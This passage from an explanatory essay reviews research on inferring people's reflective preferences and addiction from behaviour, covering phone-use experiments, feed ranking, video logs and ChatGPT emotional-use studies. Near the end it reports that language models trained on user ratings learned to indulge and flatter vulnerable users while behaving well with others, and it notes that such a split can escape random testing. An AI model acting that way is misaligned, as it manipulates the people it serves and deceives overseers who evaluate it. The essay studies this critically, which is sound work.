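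The same calculation could apply to a smoker who writes to a friend, "I wish I hadn't smoked last night." If regretful smokers are six times as likely as contented ones to write this, even odds that she regrets smoking become 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If many contented smokers also write such things because it sounds respectable, and regretful smokers are only twice as likely to, the probability is 67 per cent. How strong this evidence is depends on how sincere we assume such messages are. Speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it, and someone has to assume that people generally mean what they say, or mean it more at some times than at others.

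Choices made in advance can separate people whose ordinary behaviour is identical. For example, a gym could let members make a binding booking today for tomorrow's session. The booking is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 to the woman who wants to be fit, so she accepts it, but −1/2 to the woman who only likes being a member, so she declines. Skalse and Abate's theorem still holds, because it allows a session's reward to depend on whether the member booked it. An observer can tell the women apart by their bookings only by assuming that exercise is worth the same to each of them whether or not she has booked, but this is much easier to accept than most assumptions about biases.

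### Language models as judges of what people want

Evans and colleagues had to specify in advance every kind of explanation their program could consider, but a language model can propose explanations as it goes along. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what restaurant preferences someone might have and estimates how she would act if she had them. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each suggestion as she walks towards one restaurant or another. In the paper's first study, the program produced sensible hypotheses and drew appropriate conclusions. The restaurants could be open or closed, like the noodle shop in Beth's town, but the walkers had no temptations to resist.

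In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply joint inference to language models instead of people. They instructed the models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment, in three games where private gain conflicted with the common good. From the models' choices, they jointly estimated what each character valued and how it fell short in pursuing those values, for example by discounting later rounds, planning only one step ahead, repeating its last action or choosing at random.

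Unlike in studies of people, the researchers knew the true priorities because they had assigned them. The estimates broadly matched those priorities, with some differences between games and between language models. The researchers also measured the characters' preferences with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics. These did not consistently predict what the characters did in the games, but estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others. The findings don't carry over directly to people, since a language model playing an environmentalist has no cravings. But they show that joint inference can approximately recover known priorities outside a toy grid, and that answers to simple questions about values may not predict choices when those values conflict.

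A language model that interprets a person's wishes may also add its own bias. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared language models' choices between earlier and later rewards with those of a sample of people, and measured how far prompts could shift a model towards the present or the future. If a shop's assistant had to decide whether the smoker's morning message or her evening order expressed what she really wanted, its answer might depend partly on instructions she never saw.

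### From inference to interference

Some of this research also covers what a system should do with its conclusions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that estimates the mental state of a person with biased beliefs. At each step it can suggest an action, remind her of something or do nothing, and it chooses whichever it expects to bring the most long-term reward. Reminding a smoker of the date she set for quitting might help if she has forgotten it, but might only annoy her if she remembers.

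Armstrong and Mindermann point out a danger in choosing help this way. In their formalism, a system overrides a person's goals when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those goals badly. Manipulative advertising is a mild example. The shop might send the smoker a picture of her favourite brand at eight in the evening, prompting her to order a packet. Software that treats the order as a new wish will count the message as a success, while software that keeps her original goals fixed will count it as harm.

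Keeping the smoker's goals fixed doesn't make the system safe, however. If she isn't perfectly rational, a system that is certain of her goals and able to control her behaviour can always get her more of what she wants by taking over her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. If it matters to her that she quits by her own decision, inferring her preferences about cigarettes more accurately won't account for that. Designers have to include it among her goals or limit what the system may do to her.

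## Randomised experiments on phones and social media feeds

Experiments can offer people choices they rarely get in ordinary life, such as a free way to limit their phone use tomorrow or payment for staying off an app. If researchers assign these offers at random, later differences between the groups must come from the offers or from chance. Random assignment doesn't settle which choices express what a person wants on reflection. But the models of addiction predict different responses to such offers, so the responses can be evidence for or against each model.

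### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment on digital addiction between March and July 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use, and analysed the 1,933 who completed the study. Every participant installed an app that recorded which program was on the phone's screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all six of which I call "social media" below. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on them.

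Before the treatments began, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost nobody said too little. The rest said too much, and on average they wanted to cut their use by 34 per cent.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks, up to $150. These participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it took effect. The table compares their use with that of participants who had no bonus.

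| Three-week period | Difference in daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus announced but not yet in force | 5 minutes less |
| Bonus in force | 56 minutes less |
| First period after the bonus ended | 19 minutes less |
| Second period after the bonus ended | 12 minutes less |

Paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps reduced use by 56 minutes, or 39 per cent. People therefore valued much of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which is evidence of habit formation.

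People who planned around the habit would have cut down before the bonus started, as Becker and Murphy's rational smokers do before an expected price rise. The participants knew about the habit, since they correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. Yet in the second half of the waiting period, they used social media only about 2 minutes a day less than the others, whereas the researchers calculate that people who took full account of the habit would have cut about 16 minutes. The participants foresaw the habit but largely ignored it, which counts against rational addiction as an account of phone use.

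### Limits people set for themselves

The researchers separately gave a random 60 per cent of participants the daily time limits described earlier. The surveys asked these participants how long they wanted to spend on each app and encouraged them to set matching limits, but offered no reward for it. Some could extend a limit as soon as they reached it, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, or couldn't extend it at all.

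Of the participants who could set limits, 89 per cent at some point set ones that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the limits reduced social media use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. If participants had kept strictly to their limits, they would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but many extended the limits. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps.

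The researchers measured how much people valued the limits by asking them to choose between keeping the feature for three weeks and receiving various sums of money. A few randomly selected participants got what they chose, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits, and a fifth would give up more than $10, whereas a rational addict would give up nothing. Some participants may have wanted to please the researchers, but that explains less convincingly why they kept limits for weeks after the last survey.

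Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their social media use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent. They did so even though the researchers had just told them their recent use and offered to pay for accurate predictions. Most were therefore closer to sophisticated than naive about their total use, unlike the teenage smokers who expected to quit.

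### How the model reaches 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues used a model to estimate how much people would use social media in the long run if they had no self-control problems. In the model, a habit stock raises present use, and temptation makes an hour on social media seem worth more at the time than it did in advance. The main version assumes that people ignore how today's use will affect tomorrow's habit, which fits their weak response before the bonus began. The calculation has four steps:

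1. **Response to price.** A price of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours. If use falls in a straight line as the price rises, a price of 2.50/0.93 = $2.68 would reduce it by one hour.
2. **Temptation.** In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. A price of 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect. If the limits removed all temptation, temptation must have made an hour seem worth $1.09 more than it did in advance.
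3. **Habit.** The cut of 56 minutes led to a cut of 19 minutes in the next period, or 0.34 minutes for each minute. At that rate, the 19-minute cut accounts for about 6.4 of the 12 minutes in the final period. The other 5.6 must come from the original cut, whose effect has shrunk from 19 minutes to 5.6. About 30 per cent of the habit stock therefore survives each three-week period.
4. **Long-run effect.** If someone permanently uses social media one minute less a day, her weaker habit eventually reduces her use by a further 0.34/(1 − 0.30) = 0.49 minutes. The total reduction *T* then satisfies *T* = 24.3 + 0.49*T*, which gives about 48 minutes. This is 31 per cent of the original 153.

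The model probably underestimates the effect of temptation, because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation even though many people could extend them. Most of the 19 alternative calculations in the paper gave a larger effect.

The habit calculation, which nearly doubles the estimate from 16 to 31 per cent, is less secure. It assumes that using social media less because of a limit weakens the habit as much as using it less for money. If so, the effect of the limits should have grown as the habit faded. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. The researchers acknowledge this conflict and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that limits and payments may affect habits differently. The experiment therefore directly supports only the estimate of around 16 per cent, because 31 per cent is a prediction for a longer period than the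 researchers observed.

### Small gains and large differences

People varied widely around this average. When Allcott and colleagues reassessed the experiment in June 2026, they estimated that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A recommender designed as if every user wanted to cut down by 48 minutes would be wrong about most of them.

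Both treatments reduced behaviour that participants associated with overuse, such as losing sleep or staying on the phone longer than intended, but had small effects on well-being. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

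According to the reassessment, 0.09 is roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy. An earlier experiment in which people gave up Facebook for four weeks also found an improvement of 0.09. On a combined measure of addiction and well-being, both treatments had two to three times the effect on people who were more interested in restricting their use at the start, so people's stated wish to cut down helped to identify who would benefit.

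The researchers also put a dollar value on overuse. The loss from an hour of excess use ranges from almost nothing to $1.09, so it averages about half that. Over 0.405 excess hours a day, the loss comes to 22 cents, or $4.62 in three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. Across 254 million American users, it would be about $20.3 billion a year. But the reassessment cites estimates that single platforms bring their American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse something and still be much better off with it than without it.

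This calculation leaves out any lasting effect of past use on well-being, which the experiment couldn't measure. After a year of using social media less, a person might feel calmer or might have lost touch with friends. The calculation also leaves out how one person's use affects others. A participant who cut down still had friends who posted as usual, and she might have found it easier if they had cut down too. An experiment on scattered individuals can't show what would happen if everyone used social media less.

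Allcott and colleagues give several other reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most participants were using their phones more than usual, and short videos have become far more popular since. The participants, all 18 or over, had chosen to take part and were younger and more educated than American adults in general. Adjusting for such differences increases the estimated effect of self-control problems. The surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that merely offering the feature would have had less effect. Only about 5 per cent of participants were already using an app to limit their phone use when they joined.

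### Feeds ranked by what users say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected tweets that its users wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without seeing either feed as a whole. The researchers didn't assign people to use different feeds, so the study compares the selected tweets, not the effects of using each feed over time.

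The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so that extra time was a poor measure of which political tweets users wanted.

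The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 collected. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Some people may want these attacks even on reflection, and a feed that follows their reflective preferences will then include them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the user's own side did not increase. A platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

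In their study of young adults' news feeds, Kim and colleagues looked more closely at the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers selected people who reacted to low-quality news but gave it at most one coin. They excluded four people who didn't show this gap, so the 20 interviews can't show how common the gap is.

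In the interviews, participants built a feed for an invented person by choosing and ranking posts from a set of 15. Their feeds resembled a ranking by likes and other reactions even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They mostly explained the difference by saying that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms profit from it, and that the most opinionated users react most often. One participant had liked a conspiracy post once and then received many similar ones. But these explanations don't fully account for the participants' own behaviour in the one-minute test, where the researchers had chosen the posts. Time pressure may have contributed, since participants had to react quickly but could think more carefully about how to allocate their coins.

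Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so deliberately because they imagined themselves as a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. So asking people what they value won't always produce the feed they have in mind, because they may also need information about the posts.

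Participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement-based feed, unlike the feeds Milli and colleagues built from users' ratings. One possible reason is that participants were choosing for somebody else, and people may recommend more balanced news to others than they want for themselves.

A longer experiment, described by Northwestern University (2026), spent two months comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. Enjoyment is a different measure from whether people later think the time was well spent.

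### An assistant that asks first

A system can also ask a person about her intentions before she starts a task. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that does this for computer use. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more specific. The model then checks her screen every two seconds and estimates how far her activity has drifted from the intention. If the drift lasts four seconds, a message politely suggests that she return to her plan. She can ignore the message or mark it as mistaken.

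Twenty-two people used three tools for a week each, in randomised order: the assistant, a simple reminder that asked for their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes, and software that only recorded their activity.

| Measure | Assistant | Simple reminder | Recording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off task, as judged by a language model | 10.4% | 16.6% | not measured |
| How well activity matched the intention, rated by the user out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.23 | not measured |
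| Concentration, rated by the user out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |

The reminder improved concentration compared with recording alone, so some of the benefit may come from stating an intention. The measure of time off task needs caution because it relies on the same kind of judgement that triggers the assistant's messages. It correlated only weakly with users' own ratings, although both showed better results with the assistant. Users found the assistant more disruptive than the reminder. About half raised privacy concerns, and one turned the assistant off when making payments.

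The assistant doesn't favour work over rest. If someone says she wants to relax with YouTube, it treats a work message as the distraction. It doesn't have to infer from her behaviour what she would want on reflection, but it judges the whole session by the intention she stated. The assistant told one participant, who was chatting with other people, not to get distracted. The conversation might have been a lapse, or it might have mattered more than the original plan. Because the assistant only sends messages, the user can decide which. The experiment shows that such messages can help people follow a plan for a session, but each person used the assistant for only a week, which is too short to show whether people make better plans or come to depend on it.

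### The campaign that increased late-night viewing

Unlike the assistant's messages, the celebrity sleep clips studied by Luo and colleagues had the opposite of their intended effect. The campaign ran for eight days in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between one and five in the morning, the platform ranked clips by 28 celebrities higher for a random 10 per cent of users, until one had appeared in the user's feed. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

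Only 18.5 per cent of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2.3 per cent of the comparison group. The 14.75 per cent rise in late-night use is an average across the whole campaign group, including people who received no clip. The group's total use rose by 2.18 per cent. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign, when the platform was no longer promoting the clips.

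Several results support the researchers' explanation that the recommender learned from how users responded to the celebrities. After the campaign, the recommender also showed users more videos in other categories popular with celebrity fans, such as games and anime. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign didn't affect directly, stayed the same, so it is less likely that the clips simply made people like the platform more.

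Users became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, and the increase wasn't clearly larger in categories related to celebrities. This suggests that the clips didn't work mainly as advertisements for celebrity content, though they might have. The researchers also report that the recommender increased celebrity content most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount, as they would expect if it had been unsure about those users' tastes. That evidence is weaker, because the differences between groups of users were too small to rule out chance. Overall, the experiment gives stronger evidence that the campaign increased viewing than it gives for any explanation of the increase.

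Luo and colleagues describe the later recommendations as a better match for users' preferences because people watched more of what the platform offered. But watching a video late at night is doubtful evidence of wanting to watch it. The new videos may have been more valuable to users or only harder to stop watching. The researchers didn't measure users' welfare and leave the question open.

Allcott and colleagues propose a distinction that could help to answer it. They call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it when it is there. A feature that is merely engaging makes people want to allow themselves more time. The platform could have let people in both groups set a limit on the next night's viewing. If the campaign group had watched more but asked for stricter limits, that would have suggested that the new recommendations made it harder for them to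 stop when they wanted to. If they had asked for longer limits, that would have suggested that they valued the extra videos. Neither result would have shown how they felt after months of shorter nights, so the researchers would also have needed to follow their sleep and well-being.

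## Usage records from video platforms and chatbots

Most of what companies know about their users comes from logs of what people watched, clicked and typed. If these logs could show who was addicted, a company could find the users who needed help without asking them. Addiction in the economic sense has two components, habit and self-control problems. Logs can provide evidence of habit, because they show whether people use an app more after periods of heavy use. They provide much less evidence of self-control problems, because most logs record what people did and not what they had intended.

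### A habit model fitted to viewing records

In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for addiction in two public sets of viewing records. One contains about a million viewings by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. The other covers 1,411 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, over two months in 2020. The researchers treated viewings more than an hour apart as separate sessions.

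They adapted the habit stock from rational addiction theory and fitted this equation to each set:

preference = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCT*

Here *C* is the time a user spends on the current video, measured as log₁₀(1 + seconds), and *T* is her accumulated watching from earlier in the same session. *a* measures the initial benefit of watching, *b* how quickly that benefit wears off, and *w* how much her earlier watching adds to the value of watching more. Xu and colleagues call *w* the strength of addiction.

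Suppose *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *w* is 0.5. Preference is highest when *C* is 2 (99 seconds of watching) if there is no stock, and when *C* is 2.5 (315 seconds) if the stock is 1. A positive *w* therefore means that past watching makes longer watching more attractive, which is the reinforcement economists expect of an addictive good.

Xu and colleagues found a positive *w* in both sets of records. They report that the benefit of watching peaked after 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for the Kuaishou users, and that people then began to tire. They found almost no such pattern in records of advertisements shown and clicked on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. On a site that mixes text and video, the benefit of use rose for about 30 seconds with text and for two to three minutes with video. They conclude that short-video use follows a pattern like that of substance abuse.

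### Problems with the measurements

The researchers did not ask these users what they preferred. They calculated each preference score by adding the estimated probability that the user would click on the video to the share of it that she watched. If the estimated probability is 0.5, a user who watches three seconds of a 15-second video scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and one who watches it all scores 1.5. The increase is the same whether she loved the video or had been meaning to put the phone down. The researchers therefore assume that behaviour shows preference, which is the assumption in dispute. Watching time also appears on both sides of the equation, so some of the relationship between the two sides is built in.

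The records also don't show whether users wanted to stop, so even a well-measured positive *w* would be evidence of habit but not of a self-control problem.

Another problem is that the formula for the stock, as printed, gives the first video of a session the most weight, whereas a normal habit stock gives the most weight to the latest. The formula multiplies the time spent on the *j*th video by (1 − σ)^*j*, and the researchers set σ to 0.9, so the first video has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.01 and the third 0.001. If a user watches every video for nine seconds, so that each *C* is 1, the stock is 0.1 after one video, 0.11 after two and 0.111 after three. After forty videos, or six minutes, it has hardly changed and still mostly reflects the first video.

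If the researchers' program follows the printed formula, a positive *w* mainly reflects a difference between sessions that began with a long viewing and sessions that began with a short one. Someone with a free evening might pay more attention to every video, including the first. The program may work differently, since one of the paper's examples lists a stock of 3.17, far more than the printed formula would normally give with σ at 0.9. Xu and colleagues tried other values of σ and found that the timing of the peak changed little, but changing σ doesn't correct the order of the weights.

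The peaks are hard to interpret. They come from the ratio *a*/*b*, which in the equation is the most rewarding time to spend on a single video when the stock is zero. Xu and colleagues treat it as the length of the rising phase of a session, which is a different quantity. They also say their peaks agree with an earlier study in which students watched videos for 5.63 minutes on average, but those videos were recorded lectures, which few people consider addictive.

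The comparison with shopping is weak evidence too. The preference score depends partly on how much of a video someone watches, a measure that may not apply to an advertisement on a shopping site. Shoppers also tend to stop when they have found what they came for.

Xu and colleagues report that young people are more prone to addiction. They base this on figures of 35.9 per cent for users aged 18 to 35, 34.1 per cent for those aged 36 to 55 and 30.0 per cent for older users. These add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to be each age group's share of the users with a positive *w*. Without the ages of all the users, they don't show that young people were more likely to have a positive *w*.

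### Simulated users and more varied feeds

The researchers then built AddictSim, a language model trained to predict how long a user will watch the next video. During training, it received rewards calculated from the fitted equation, first with average values of *a*, *b* and *w* and then with values for each user. On the volunteers' records, its average error in predicting total watch time per session was 11 per cent lower than that of a model trained with the best alternative method.

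Xu and colleagues used AddictSim to test two methods of making a feed more varied. Both reordered the videos in a session to make less popular categories more prominent. The simulated peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and *w* became negative. They conclude that variety reduces addiction and suggest such feeds for teenagers.

This result relies on the same equation both to train the simulated users and to measure their addiction. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a feed can also shorten viewing either by being less moreish or by being less valuable, so a feed of boring videos might pass this test. An experiment could offer real users both feeds and ask which they would choose for the next day.

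Xu and colleagues write that their method also has a commercial use. For adults, a platform could identify when users tire of similar videos and schedule content to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout". A company could therefore use the same estimate of *w* to protect its users or to keep them watching.

Bolis and colleagues simulated a recommender interacting with a user who has habitual and planning systems. Their simulation includes the harm to the user that viewing records leave out. Brief use gives the user a moderate reward, while prolonged use risks a separate state of after-effects. The recommender chooses among four kinds of content and learns from whether the user accepts its choices, giving more weight to recent responses. Over 900 runs of each setting, the recommender learned what users accepted and could steer them towards overuse.

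Bolis and colleagues knew what was good for their simulated users, but the recommender could learn only from what those users accepted or refused. Xu and colleagues are limited in much the same way as the recommender, because they have real people's responses but no independent record of what was good for those people.

### Comparing logs with what users report

A more direct test is to ask people about their use and then look at their logs. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users with six questions adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction. The questions covered preoccupation, needing more over time, using the app to change one's mood, failed attempts to cut down, distress when unable to use it, and conflict with the rest of life. The researchers classed people as "highly likely addicted"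 if they scored at least three out of five on four or more questions, or agreed that they considered themselves addicted. This group made up 27 per cent of the sample.

European data protection law gives people a right to copies of their own data, and 107 participants obtained and donated their viewing histories.

| Measure | Less likely addicted | Moderately likely | Highly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
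| Daily viewing | 50 minutes | 62 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Average session | 8.1 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Time between sessions | 9 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Share of viewing between 6 am and 6 pm | 51% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of videos watched to the end | 29% | 31% | 29% |

The people most likely to be addicted watched more in total, and more of it at night, but their sessions were about as long as everyone else's and they finished about the same share of videos. These results count against looking for addiction within a session, as Xu and colleagues do, and against treating the share of a video watched as a sign of it. How often someone comes back is more informative, although it doesn't distinguish people who are highly likely to be addicted from those who are moderately likely to be.

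Yang and colleagues then trained a classifier to identify the highly likely group from features such as daily viewing time and the gaps between sessions. It identified 46 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of the others. If it did equally well on all 1,590 people surveyed, it would flag about 350, including about 150 outside the group, and miss about 235 in it. A platform with far more data could probably do better. But Yang and colleagues stress that addiction is a matter of harm, and doctors don't diagnose alcohol addiction by counting drinks. The survey isn't a diagnosis either, though it at least includes questions about failed attempts to stop.

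### Signs of attachment in ChatGPT conversations

Chatbot logs, unlike viewing histories, may include users' own descriptions of how they feel. Someone who types "I should have been asleep an hour ago" has recorded a conflict between what they are doing and what they think they should do, which watch time alone would not show.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched over three million conversations for emotional content. They used a language model to answer set questions about each conversation, so that no person had to read it. Five broad questions covered loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If the answer to a relevant one was yes, the model answered more specific questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT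 had called the user by a pet name. The analysis produced about 36 million answers.

The researchers focused on people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any day counted as a heavy user from then on. Heavy users showed more emotional cues than a random sample of voice users. But even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed a typical cue rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

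OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) points out that an average across all users would hide this small group, and describes emotional engagement as rare in ordinary use. If OpenAI watched only averages, it could make ChatGPT much worse for these people without noticing.

Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey about whether people saw ChatGPT more as a tool or as a companion. They could match about 400 of these to conversations mainly in English. People who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional cues, which suggests that the automatic method detects something users would recognise. But people who consider a chatbot a friend don't necessarily wish they used it less.

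Phang and colleagues looked for escalation by following heavy users for up to three months and fitting a straight line to the daily share of each person's conversations that contained a given cue. The line was flat or falling for most people and rose for a minority. Falling lines may have been more common because someone who entered the group after one unusually intense day, perhaps following a bereavement, would tend to return to normal afterwards. The researchers say they can't tell whether the rising lines reflect the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives. They ran a randomised trial alongside this analysis to gather evidence about causes.

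Later that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its definition of concerning use includes exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which comes closer to measuring harm than a count of messages does. Of the 400 million weekly users ChatGPT had in early 2025, 0.15 per cent would be 600,000 people.

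OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and that a system for detecting something so rare will produce false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is dependent, and the system detects 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 800 correctly and 999 wrongly, and the company would report a rate of 0.18 per cent. That figure is useful for planning, but if the company told every flagged user that they were too attached, it would be wrong about more than half of them.

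### Disagreement over "chatbot addiction"

It is still unsettled whether heavy chatbot use can be a clinical addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies do not establish a distinct behavioural addiction. People can form bonds with chatbots that matter to them, and may rely on chatbots for comfort, without having a disorder. Problematic use involves losing control, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite harm.

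The researchers had lost the records of their original search for the review and had to rebuild the list of studies, which they don't claim is complete. Two of the 12 studies had not gone through peer review. The studies don't establish an addiction, but they don't rule one out either, particularly if few of them measured loss of control.

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* similarly warns against treating intensive or habitual ChatGPT use as an illness. It notes that researchers have developed at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Such scales may also miss what users mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing measures of AI dependence corresponded poorly with young adults' own reports of feeling dependent, although those who felt dependent used chatbots more often.

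Other users describe their dependence by what they gave up. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user wrote that near-daily use had cut into sleep, schoolwork and time with other people. The chatbot company's log would have shown the near-daily use and perhaps the late hours, but probably not the effect on schoolwork or time with others.

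### Three explanations for the same log

Suppose a company's records show that a woman talked to its chatbot for 20 minutes a night in January and 90 minutes a night in March. Her use has persisted and grown, and the records also show whether she is now among the heaviest users. The company could predict that she will probably keep using it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who interacted more intensively with chatbots at the start of the study were more likely to be using them at follow-up, whereas using them for companionship made no significant difference.

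A woman who spends hours with a chatbot may be practising Spanish for a new job, or she may have lost her husband and find the conversations a comfort. Or she may decide each evening to stop at ten and still be talking at midnight. Usage time alone can't distinguish these cases. The text of her conversations would probably show that she was practising Spanish. It might also show that she had meant to stop earlier if she mentioned it, but many people don't tell a chatbot that they wish they were using it less. A company could ask her in the afternoon how long she wants to spend on the chatbot that night, then compare her answer with what she does. If she regularly exceeded her own limit, the company would have evidence of a self-control problem, though it still wouldn't know whether its chatbot had caused it.

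## Experiments on chatbots and their users

Experiments can show whether a chatbot caused a change in its user, which usage records can't. Researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, or train the same model in different ways. Such experiments provide good evidence that people's immediate approval rewards chatbots for indulging them. There is less evidence that users end up worse off, and most of it concerns attachment to the chatbot.

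### What approval rewards

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to indulge the users who gave good ratings to indulgent replies, including one user with a drug problem. This happened even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable in this way, and the models went on behaving well with everyone else.

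Training on ratings favours this split. Suppose 98 users in 100 rate an honest reply 7 and an indulgent one 3, while the other two, who are vulnerable, rate the honest reply 4 and the indulgent one 9. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 6.94. One that indulges only the two vulnerable users gets 7.04, so training pushes the chatbot to tell users apart. A test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable ones.

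Simulated users may not respond as real ones would, especially when they stand in for people with addictions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes two small language models playing a heroin user who had to choose between money now and more money later. The smaller model gave extreme reasons for taking the money now. The larger one made up a story about building better habits in recovery and argued for waiting, although real heroin users tend to be more impulsive than other people. The experiment by Williams and colleagues therefore shows what training does when some users reward indulgence, but not how many real users reward it.

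Experiments suggest that many people do reward flattery. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic model, meaning one that agrees too readily, or a model that didn't flatter them. Those who used the sycophantic model were significantly less willing to try to repair the conflict, possibly because its replies mentioned the other person less often. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

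A developer who trained on these participants' ratings would make the model more flattering. But willingness to repair a conflict is only an intention, and some people in a quarrel have nothing to apologise for. The "dependence" in the title refers to trust and the wish to return, which is much weaker than being unable to stop. The experiment shows most clearly that people can prefer advice that leaves out the other person's side of a quarrel. Yet *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that truthfulness is among the traits people mention most often when researchers ask what they want from AI.

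### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether users' first impressions last. They found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to the model seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and gradually revealing more about itself. Adding this pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

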